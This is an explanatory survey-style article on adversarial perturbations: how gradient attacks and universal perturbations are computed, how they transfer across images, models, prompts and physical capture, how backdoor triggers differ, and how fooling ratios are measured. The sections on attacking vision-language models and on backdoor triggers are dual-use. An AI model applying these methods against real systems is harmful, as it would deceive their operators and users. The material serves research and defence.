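# What makes an adversarial perturbation work across inputs and models

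## Adversarial perturbations and the ways they generalise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. The textbook target is an image classifier, a program that gives each photograph one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich.

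Spammers were attacking simpler systems by 2004, padding their messages with innocuous words to get past linear spam filters. With deep networks, which stack many layers of simple units, the surprise was how small a change could fool them. Szegedy and colleagues worked partly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while perturbations about one-sixteenth that size, computed for the model under attack, left none.

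Each of those perturbations was calculated for one image and one model, but some also fooled other models. When the group fed digits perturbed for one MNIST model to five others, those models got between 2% and 87% of them wrong, depending on the pair. Researchers have since found single perturbations that work on most images, and others that work on models the attacker has never seen, in printed photographs, or under many different text instructions. They still dispute why only some perturbations generalise, and much of the founding evidence comes from image networks that are now old.

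### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score, called a logit, for each label. The label with the highest logit is the prediction, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on x, where θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows large as the probability approaches zero.

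The gradient of the loss with respect to the input x has one entry for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss increases with that value. An attack adjusts x to raise the loss while keeping θ fixed, whereas training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed data.

An attacker with no limit could swap the picture for another one, so researchers set a budget, written ξ here and ε in many papers, on the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every value change by up to ξ. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set ξ to 2,000 in ℓ2 and to 10 in ℓ∞. The average picture in their test set, from the ImageNet collection of photographs, has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so both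 budgets are about 4% of the average norm. They are still different constraints, because a pattern that changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 10 meets the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. Neither norm closely matches what people notice, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, judge such norms unreliable as measures of visibility.

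The cheapest way to spend an ℓ∞ budget is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full ξ, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and corrects itself as it goes:

1. Start from the input, or from a random point within the budget around it.
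2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ξ from the original back to the limit, and return to step 2.

As a formula, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the pulling-back, or projection. To force one chosen wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

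In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this procedure on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss climbed and levelled off within a few steps. They restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single images and reached a similar loss each time. Yet the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and their directions from the image were nearly at right angles to one another. A single image and model therefore have many different perturbations of about equal strength, and the basic procedure does not favour those that would also work on other images or models. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points with a higher loss.

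The method is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the old warning that the one-step method underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability.

### A linear example

Tiny changes to an input can add up even in a model with no layers. Suppose a model takes 10,000 input values, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and sums the results to get the score s(x) = w·x. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly zero.

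Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every input value moves by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they add 1. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The score then typically changes by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less, although the two perturbations have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general case: with n inputs, an average weight size of m and a change of ε per value, the score shifts by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε, which is why images, which have many thousands of values, are so easy to attack.

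Since s(x + v) = s(x) + w·v, adding the pattern v shifts the score by 1 for any picture x, and an attacker can compute v from the weights alone. This suggests that one perturbation might work on many inputs.

This is only a hint, because the same shift affects inputs differently. Adding the pattern moves an input that scored −0.6 to 0.4, which changes its label. An input that scored −3 keeps its label, and one that was already positive moves further from the boundary. To change the labels of positive inputs, the attacker has to subtract the pattern. A universal direction is a line along which most inputs can cross the boundary, provided the attacker picks the sign for each. This is a weaker condition than for a universal perturbation, which is one fixed change that alters the output on most inputs.

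Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. The sign of each pixel's weight set the direction of its shift, and they reversed the directions between the two classes to push each towards the other. From such results they concluded that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it starts from, and that this is why perturbations generalise across clean examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates generalisation across models with two logistic regressions, which were trained on different subsets of the same 3s and 7s but learned similar weights and so had similar adversarial examples.

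It is doubtful how far this linear account carries over to deep networks. Many of them are linear only within separate regions of input space, each with its own effective weights. If the linear account held exactly, an image and its perturbed version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, and found that the fast-gradient direction crossed more regions than a random one. Zhang and colleagues consider the cause of adversarial examples an open question, but note that the attack derived from the linear account is still widely used. The arithmetic does explain how invisible changes can add up to a large one, but only experiments can show whether a deep network responds to a fixed pattern in the same way from one photograph to the next.

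### Adversariality and its kinds of generalisation

Zhang and colleagues use the word adversariality for the property of a perturbed input that makes a model answer wrongly. How much of it an input has depends on the measure. A test that counts any changed answer as a success will report more of it than a test that demands one particular wrong answer. A perturbation generalises when it keeps its effect on inputs, models or conditions that played no part in computing it. (This has nothing to do with a classifier's performance on new, unaltered data, which is its test accuracy.)

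The survey classifies generalisation by what changes between computing the perturbation and using it in an attack. A perturbation that still works when the image changes is called universal. Generalisation to a different model is usually called transferability, where the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and tries it on a target model. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* describes two ways to get a source model. The attacker can train one on their own data and rely partly on luck, or can send inputs to the target, record its answers and train a model to imitate them. With the second method, the attack succeeds more often as the imitation improves. Papers name these attacks inconsistently. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) calls an attack through a source model grey-box and an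 attack by queries alone black-box, while Zhang and colleagues use the two terms in nearly the opposite way.

A perturbation on a printed sign also has to survive the printer, the camera, and changes in distance, angle and light. Researchers measure this with the destruction rate, the share of adversarial examples that stop working after printing or photographing. Finely detailed patterns have high destruction rates, and according to Zhang and colleagues, perturbations from the crude one-step method survive capture better than those from its iterative successors. Attackers compensate by simulating the physical conditions, randomly transforming the image many times and combining the gradients from all the versions.

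Generalising across text prompts became relevant with vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and reply in text. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tried to make three of these models, Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, answer "unknown" to any question about a picture. A perturbation computed with one prompt worked poorly with others. Computing it over several prompts at once helped, but beyond ten the gain was marginal. Their own method did better by altering the prompts during the computation to counteract the perturbation, so that it had to work against increasingly difficult prompts. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced the main results. The survey also lists a related technique that tunes an image against a body of harmful text instead of a set of prompts.

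The method is nearly the same for each kind of generalisation. An attacker computes the perturbation over a sample of whatever will vary, such as images, models, camera conditions or prompts, and then tests it on members outside the sample. But success at one kind of generalisation does not ensure success at another. When Luo and colleagues changed the image as well as the prompt, success rates fell to near zero. Rates were also near zero for transfer between models of very different design, and only about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. A tighter limit on the perturbations cannot be the reason, because they could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, compared with 10/255 for the universal perturbations of 2016. But the attack was harder in another way, because it had to produce one exact word.

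The two oldest kinds of generalisation are across images and across models. Co and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on whether a perturbation generalises across both, only across images, only across models, or across neither. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Case | Works on other inputs | Works on other models | What the attacker must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
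| Input-specific | no | no | the input and the target model |
| Transferable only | no | yes | the input |
| Universal only | yes | no | the target model |
| Cross-model universal | yes | yes | neither |

Real perturbations fall between the rows of the table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on VGG-19, an image-classification network, that changed the predicted label for 77.8% of test images on VGG-19 and for more than 53% on each of five other networks. They called such perturbations "to some extent" doubly universal.

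### Why it matters what the attacker can do in advance

An input-specific perturbation requires a new calculation for each input and full knowledge of the model. Mittal and colleagues report that one such method, the cross-prompt method, took more than six hours on a large graphics processor to perturb 50 images, or about seven minutes each. A universal perturbation is calculated once and can then be applied to each new image with a single addition.

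Timing can limit an attacker more than computation does. *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) points out that both the one-step method and projected gradient descent require the attacker to know the classifier's full input, which it calls impractical. To disturb a live signal or a camera feed this way, an attacker would need to have the input before the model does. A perturbation that works on most inputs removes that requirement, and one that also transfers between models removes the need for access to the target model. An attacker could prepare it in advance and use it against many systems.

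Where the table lists "Neither", the attacker still usually needs sample inputs that resemble the real ones and a source model that resembles the target, and has no guarantee that the result will carry over. Many attackers would gain nothing from generality. Someone who wants a particular photograph to receive a particular label already has the input, and Co and colleagues note that input-specific perturbations may be easier to craft for such narrow aims.

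## Universal perturbations and how they are computed

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a universal perturbation v by two conditions. Write k(x) for the label the classifier gives to an input x, and μ for the distribution the inputs come from, such as natural photographs. Then v is universal if

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from μ

The first condition keeps the pattern within the budget, under whichever norm p the attacker has chosen. The second sets a minimum fooling ratio. With δ = 0.2, for example, v has to change the label of at least 80% of inputs. (Many later papers write δ for the perturbation itself and ε for the budget.)

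The definition does not fix δ, so universality is a matter of degree. A pattern that changes 78% of labels is universal at δ = 0.25 but not at δ = 0.2, and it might fail at both on a different kind of picture. A fooling ratio reported with its budget and test images is therefore more informative than the word "universal". The second condition also compares the model's new answer only with its old one, not with the correct label. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) object that the fooling ratio rises even when the perturbation corrects a wrong answer, and they report the model's accuracy instead.

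### One vector or one direction

In the linear model of the previous section, adding the pattern v raised every score by 1, and the sign of the score decided between two labels. Suppose half the inputs score between −1 and 0 and the other half between 0 and 1. Adding v changes the labels of only the inputs with negative scores, so the fooling ratio is 50%. A larger v doesn't increase this ratio, and no single vector is universal for any δ below 0.5. The model still has a perfect universal direction, because an attacker who can choose whether to add or subtract v for each input can change every label.

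The limit is much looser with more labels. In a linear classifier with 1,000 labels, each with its own weights, a large enough perturbation can raise the score of "otter" above all the others for every picture. The only labels that stay the same belong to pictures the classifier already called otters, about 0.1% of all pictures if the labels are equally common, so one vector can be almost perfectly universal. The fooling ratios below come mostly from ImageNet classifiers, which have 1,000 labels, and it isn't safe to assume that they hold for a detector that only answers yes or no.

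Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a universal direction when they retrained a network on perturbed images in one experiment. They added αv to each image, where α was the smallest multiplier that changed the image's label. They found that the network overfitted less than when they added the same v to every image.

### The iterative algorithm

To find a universal perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a base set of images x₁, …, xₘ and build v up from small pushes:

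1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next image xᵢ. If v already changes its label, leave v alone and move on.
3. Otherwise find the smallest extra push r, in ℓ2 length, that takes xᵢ + v across the decision boundary.
4. Add r to v. If the result exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern that does not.
5. After each pass through the base set, measure the fooling ratio on it. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise start another pass.

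Step 3 uses DeepFool, the same authors' earlier method for single images. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The correction in step 4 is the same projection as in projected gradient descent, except that under ℓ2 it shrinks the whole pattern to length ξ.

The algorithm looks for a pattern that is small enough, not the smallest one. Its result depends on the order of the images in the base set, so shuffling them gives a different v.

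The algorithm can also undo its own work. Suppose the base set for the two-label linear model has just two pictures, A with a score of −0.6 and B with a score of 0.5. To change A's label, the algorithm adds a push worth slightly more than 0.6. That moves B up to about 1.1, so B needs a push of about −1.1, which takes A back to its original label. Each pass repeats this cycle, so the algorithm never stops. Deep networks offer more ways to find one pattern that works on different pictures, but Shafahi and colleagues note that convergence isn't guaranteed there either. *Fast-UAP* (2019) describes a milder form of the problem, in which a new push points partly against the accumulated pattern and shrinks it. To counter this, it prefers pushes that point in a similar direction to the accumulated pattern, even when they are not the smallest. According to Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A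 Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, this raised the fooling ratio by 9% over the original algorithm and sped up convergence.

### The first fooling ratios

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six ImageNet classifiers, with a base set of 10,000 images, about ten for each label. They then added each network's pattern to 50,000 images that were not used to compute it. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 10, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of these images, depending on the network. Under the ℓ2 budget of 2,000, the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. On CaffeNet, one of the six, random patterns with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed only 10% of labels.

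The norm affects which network looks most vulnerable. Of the six networks, VGG-16 had the highest fooling ratio under ℓ2 (90.3%) and the second lowest under ℓ∞ (78.3%), so these figures do not support a general ranking of the networks by robustness.

The patterns worked almost as well on new images as on the base set. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 under ℓ2. This is surprising because each pattern has 150,528 adjustable values, fifteen times the number of images in the base set, so it could have fit peculiarities of those 10,000 images and failed on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute its success to similarities between the decision boundaries around different images, which a later section examines.

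### Universality as learning from samples

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the search for pushes with a single objective, the average loss over the base set:

maximise (1/m) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

This works like ordinary training, except that it changes the pattern v instead of the weights and maximises the loss instead of minimising it. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) calls the problem "empirical risk maximization", after the empirical risk minimization of ordinary training. The base set is the training data, and the fooling ratio on new images measures how well v generalises. Overfitting, sample size and the choice of optimiser therefore matter here too. The labels yᵢ can be the model's own predictions on the clean images, so the attacker does not need anyone to annotate the base set.

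The usual loss has no upper limit, so a perturbation can score well by greatly raising the loss on a single image. Raising one image's loss to 1,000 and leaving 99 others at zero gives an average of 10, which is higher than if all hundred had a loss of 5. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β. With β = 9, an image's loss reaches the cap when the model gives its label a probability of about 0.0001, and lowering the probability further adds nothing. In the example, the single image would then contribute only 0.09 to the average. In their tests on Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier, the capped loss produced stronger attacks than the uncapped one.

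The computation is projected gradient descent with one change. At each step the attacker takes a small batch B of images and averages their gradients:

vₜ₊₁ = Π( vₜ + α · sign( (1/|B|) Σ ∇ᵥ L(θ, xᵢ + vₜ, yᵢ) ) ), with the sum over the images in B

The older iterative algorithm has to process images one by one, so it cannot use a graphics processor's ability to handle a batch in parallel. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with the averaged-gradient method, giving both the same 5,000 images, ten passes and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. On Inception-V1, the iterative algorithm took 9,856 seconds and reduced accuracy on new images from 69.7% to 40.7%, while the averaged gradient took 482 seconds and reduced it to 19.8%. On VGG-16, the iterative algorithm took 6,076 seconds and reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0%, while the averaged gradient took 953 seconds and reduced it to 22.5%. Because the number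 of passes was fixed, the comparison does not measure how far the iterative algorithm would reduce accuracy if it ran for longer.

The optimiser also mattered. On CIFAR-10, plain gradient steps reduced a network's accuracy to 42.6%, while steps that used only the gradient's sign reduced it to 13.8%.

### How many images an attacker needs

Even a small base set gives a usable perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 500 images to compute a pattern that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images. Since ImageNet has 1,000 labels, at least half of them had no example in the base set.

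Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, measured how the number of images in the base set affects the fooling ratio on ResNet-152, using a method described below. The ratio was 61.5% with 1,000 images, 73.2% with 2,000, 78.2% with 4,000, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 images added about 26 points, while going from 10,000 to 50,000 added only 4. Shafahi and colleagues also found that attacks on Inception-V3 improved markedly once there were more images than labels. However, the number of images needed depends on the method. The 2021 survey describes a method based on the network's internal sensitivities that reached a fooling ratio of about 60% with 64 images, and Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use no images.

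*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses a trade-off in choosing the batch size. Gradients from small batches vary a lot from step to step, and taking the sign discards their size. If one step's gradient for a pixel is 1.00 and the next step's is −0.01, the two moves cancel exactly, even though the first gradient is 100 times larger. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues argue, by analogy with network training, that they tend to lead to sharp peaks of the loss, where a slight change in the images or model destroys the perturbation's effect. In their experiments, fooling ratios rose with batch size up to a point and then fell.

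They solve this by summing the gradients from many small batches and taking the sign only once. In the example above, the sum is 0.99, so the large gradient still determines the sign. At the usual budget, this method's average fooling ratio over five networks was 95.9%, compared with 82.5% for the iterative algorithm.

Other recent work makes the base images harder to attack. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* describes a method from 2022 that changes each base image, within a small radius, to weaken the perturbation's effect, then strengthens the perturbation against the changed image. Luo and colleagues did much the same with text prompts. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) replaces gradients with an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the best of many candidate patterns.

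### Generators

The methods described so far produce one perturbation per run. An attacker can instead train a generator, a second neural network that turns random numbers into perturbations, and then use it to produce as many as they like.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, feed 100 random numbers into a generator network. They scale its output to fit the budget, add it to an image and pass the result to the target classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The generator's loss falls as the classifier's score for the image's original label drops relative to the highest score among the other labels, and it includes a penalty on the size of the pattern. Because the generator doesn't take the image as input, it can only learn patterns that work on images in general. On ImageNet, with budgets equivalent to those of 2016, the generator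 did slightly better than the iterative algorithm under ℓ∞ but worse on two of three networks under ℓ2.

Mopuri and colleagues added a second term to the loss to reward variety. It adds two different generated patterns to the same image and increases the difference between the label probabilities the classifier assigns to the two results. Giving this term more weight lowered the fooling ratio. On ResNet-50, the ratio was 89.0% when the term had a tenth of the weight of the fooling term, 86.6% when the weights were equal, and 76.3% when it had ten times the weight. They also moved in small steps from one set of random numbers to another and found that the resulting perturbations changed gradually and stayed effective, so at least some universal perturbations lie in connected regions.

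The table gives fooling ratios, in per cent, on the 50,000 test images, with each perturbation tested on the network it was computed for. All three methods used base sets of 10,000 images.

| Network | Iterative, ℓ2 budget | Iterative, ℓ∞ budget | Generator of Mopuri and colleagues, ℓ∞ | Summed gradients of Liu and colleagues, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet / AlexNet | 85.6 | 93.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
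| VGG-F | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0 | 78.9 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 94.0 |

The ratios rose, by 20 points for VGG-16, while the networks in each row stayed essentially the same. The early figures were therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable these networks are, and some of the differences between networks came from the algorithm. Under the ℓ∞ budget, VGG-16 was among the hardest to fool in 2016 and the easiest in 2023.

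### Many perturbations, fewer labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the base set to produce five perturbations for GoogLeNet. They measured the similarity of each pair by the normalised inner product, which is 1 for perturbations pointing the same way and 0 for perturbations at right angles. No pair scored above 0.1, which they took as a sign of diversity. Mopuri and colleagues disagreed because they thought the same algorithm's perturbations looked very much alike.

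Both observations can be true. The inner product compares two patterns pixel by pixel, so a set of stripes and the same stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle score zero, even though they look similar. A score of 0.1 is also not negligible for patterns with 150,528 values. Two random patterns of that size typically score about 0.003, so the five perturbations may share far more than they would by chance.

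Attempts at defence give better evidence that there are many distinct perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images to which they had added patterns from a pool of ten. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After they repeated the procedure with a fresh pool, a new perturbation fooled it on 80.0%. Shafahi and colleagues instead updated the perturbation at every training step, which their faster method made practical. An AlexNet trained this way had 42.0% accuracy under a universal attack, compared with 3.9% for a normally trained AlexNet, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 49.5% compared with 56.4%.

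The wrong labels vary less than the patterns do. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images moved to. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to one dominant label. The algorithm did not target these labels, and the group conjectured that they occupy large regions of the space of images. The otter example suggests why something like this should happen, since a single vector that raises one label's score will move images from many other labels to it.

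"A few dominant labels" is a slight exaggeration. Mopuri and colleagues counted how many labels made up 95% of VGG-F's predictions on perturbed images. The count was 173 for the iterative algorithm's perturbation and 257 for their own generator, which is rewarded for variety. If the predictions were spread evenly over all 1,000 labels, the count would be 950.

### Newer vision models

All the networks in the table are convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. Many current vision models are transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. *CaptionFool* (2026), which attacks image-captioning programs, says this makes transformers sturdier than convolutional networks, but still vulnerable. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes that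 universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have shown limitations on transformers.

Attackers have responded by changing the method. *LAMP* (2026) learns universal perturbations for models that take several images at once, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, slightly more than in 2016. Using two perturbations instead of one raised the success rate considerably, but adding more helped little. A larger budget also helped little and made the perturbations easier to see. These models answer in text, so the attack's success rates are not comparable with fooling ratios. There seems to be no set of fooling ratios for the newest image classifiers as complete as the one from 2016, so the high figures in the table are best read as describing convolutional networks of the 2010s.

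### Perturbations for some classes only

An attacker may want to disturb only certain classes, since a system that suddenly gets everything wrong attracts attention. A pattern that fooled the model on every image from 5 of 100 equally common classes, and on no others, would have a fooling ratio of 5% over all images. It would therefore not be universal, even though it is one fixed vector. It would be universal if μ contained only those five classes.

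Computing a universal perturbation only from images of chosen classes does not confine its effect to those classes. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed one from five classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. Accuracy on those classes fell by 63.2 points, from 65.2% to 2.0%, but accuracy on the other 95 classes also fell, by 53.7 points. To reduce this side effect, the group had to draw half of each batch from the other classes and add a second loss to preserve the network's predictions on them. Accuracy then fell by 48.8 points on the five classes and 17.3 on the rest. On these networks, at least, the perturbation generalized across classes without being optimized to, and restricting it weakened the attack on the chosen classes.

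### Visible patches

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous picture, such as a sticker, that an attacker places somewhere in the scene. Like a universal perturbation, it can work on many images, but the size of the change it makes is not limited to a small budget. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image. If it changes each colour value in that area by 100, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is ten times the 2016 limit, and the ℓ2 norm is about 8,660, more than four times the limit for that norm. Because a patch replaces the pixels it covers, the change in pixel values differs from image to image even though the patch stays the same.

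Results about patches do not automatically apply to small perturbations. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patch attacks developed for convolutional networks also worked on transformers that decide whether an image shows a person. The transformers' resistance depended strongly on the size of the dataset used in their initial training and on the training method. These results show that transformers are vulnerable to a fixed attack, but not how they would respond to a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 10 units.

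### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a fixed pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen label on almost any input, and it can look exactly like a universal perturbation. The trigger works because the attacker has tampered with the model's training so that the model associates the pattern with that label. A universal perturbation instead exploits weaknesses in a model nobody has tampered with.

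One can tell a backdoor trigger from a universal perturbation by adding the pattern to inputs of a clean model trained for the same task. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) makes this test precise by defining a trigger as weak if adding it raises the share of inputs that a clean model assigns to the chosen label by no more than a small margin, such as 10 percentage points. A universal perturbation aimed at that label would raise the share far more.

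Wang and Zhao applied the test to published backdoor attacks on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and found that many of the triggers also misled clean models. They conclude that some of the success credited to planted backdoors came from ordinary adversarial perturbations. They also planted backdoors with weak triggers that survived distillation, so a trigger does not need to mislead clean models to work. Still, a pattern can be both a planted trigger and an adversarial perturbation, and someone without a clean model for comparison cannot tell how much of the effect the attacker planted.

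## How adversariality is measured

A fooling ratio is the fraction of predicted labels that change, but many papers report a different measure, sometimes under the same name, so a single experiment can yield quite different percentages. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right. An attacker adds a perturbation v to every image, and 600 predictions change: 550 of the 800 that were right and 50 of the 200 that were wrong. Ten of those 50 become right, and the other 40 change from one wrong label to another. The classifier is now right on 260 images, the 250 that stayed right plus the 10 that became right.

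| Measure | Images counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Success among images first classified correctly | 550 | 800 | 69% |
| Error on perturbed images | 740 | 1,000 | 74% |
| Fall in accuracy | 800 − 260 = 540 | 1,000 | 54 points (80% to 26%) |

### Measures that count labels

As before, k(x) is the predicted label and y the correct one. Let n be the number of test images, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The fooling ratio is

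(1/n) Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ + v) ≠ k(xᵢ) ]

In the example it counts the ten corrected images as successes, the flaw that Shafahi and colleagues objected to.

A second measure looks only at the images the classifier had right:

Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ) = yᵢ and k(xᵢ + v) ≠ yᵢ ] / Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

This is the share of correct answers that the perturbation makes wrong. It ignores the other 200 images and doesn't reflect how accurate the classifier was to begin with. If a model got only ten images right and the perturbation made seven of them wrong, the result would be 70%. *SAIPAS* (2025), which covers attacks on radar image recognition, calls this measure the "fooling rate". *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses the same name for the share of labels that change. The perturbation in the example therefore has a fooling rate of 69% by one definition and 60% by the other.

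In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) measure success against the original image's correct label. They note that success could also be measured against the model's answer on the original image, or against the correct label of the perturbed image, which may differ if the change is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8. All three definitions agree if the model classifies the original image correctly and the perturbation does not change what the image shows.

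The error on perturbed images is simpler still:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ + v) ≠ yᵢ ]

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the attack success rate in a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. The rate includes mistakes the attack did not cause, unless the test set excludes images the model already misclassified. In the example, 190 of the 740 errors were errors before the attack, and an attack that changed nothing would have a 20% success rate. This may affect the benchmark's results for a network trained on perturbed images to resist them. The one-step gradient method scored 40.0% on that network, its iterative version 39.7%, and a stronger version with momentum 40.6%. The network's error rate on clean images should be reported with these scores, because a high rate could explain why attacks of different strength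 scored so similarly.

Subtracting the clean error gives the fall in accuracy:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ) = yᵢ ] − (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ + v) = yᵢ ]

The fall in accuracy is the best measure of how much a perturbation damages a system's usefulness, because it offsets the answers made wrong with those corrected. It can never exceed the fooling ratio, because accuracy changes only when predicted labels change. But it depends heavily on the original accuracy, as a classifier that starts at 50% can lose at most 50 points. It also doesn't show changes that cancel out. If a perturbation made 100 right answers wrong and corrected 100 wrong ones in a test set of 1,000 inputs, the fall in accuracy would be zero, but the fooling ratio would be at least 20%.

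For an attack that aims at one label t, the targeted success rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[ k(xᵢ + v) = t ]

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) measures the strength of a targeted universal perturbation by the rate at which it moves images to the target label t. This rate doesn't count images that move to other wrong labels, so an attack can score zero even if it makes the classifier mislabel every image.

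The targeted success rate also has a baseline that depends on the number of labels. With ten equally common labels, about 10% of images have the target label t before perturbation, whereas with 1,000 labels only 0.1% do. A targeted success rate of 12% is therefore barely above the baseline with ten labels but far above it with 1,000. One remedy is to exclude images that already had the target label. If 320 of 1,000 perturbed images are labelled "otter" and 20 of them had that label originally, the raw rate is 32% and the corrected rate is 300/980, or 31%. The attacker also has to choose t in advance, because untargeted universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few dominant labels, and someone who chooses t after seeing the results can report one of those labels as the intended target.

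### Loss and confidence

Counts of labels have only two outcomes per image, so they cannot distinguish a perturbation that nearly works from one that does nothing. The change in loss can:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ) − L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Another continuous measure is the margin M(x), the probability the model assigns to the correct label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other label. The margin is positive only when the model is right. The average drop in the margin measures how much confidence the perturbation removes.

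Neither quantity measures how many predictions change. Suppose v reduces one image's margin from 0.9 to 0.1 and another's from 0.05 to −0.05. The first margin falls eight times as much, but only the second image changes label. Comparisons between models can also mislead. Doubling every logit of a network leaves its predictions unchanged but makes its probabilities more extreme, which raises the loss on its mistakes. A larger increase in loss on one network than on another may therefore reflect a difference in the scale of their outputs.

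### From one budget to a curve

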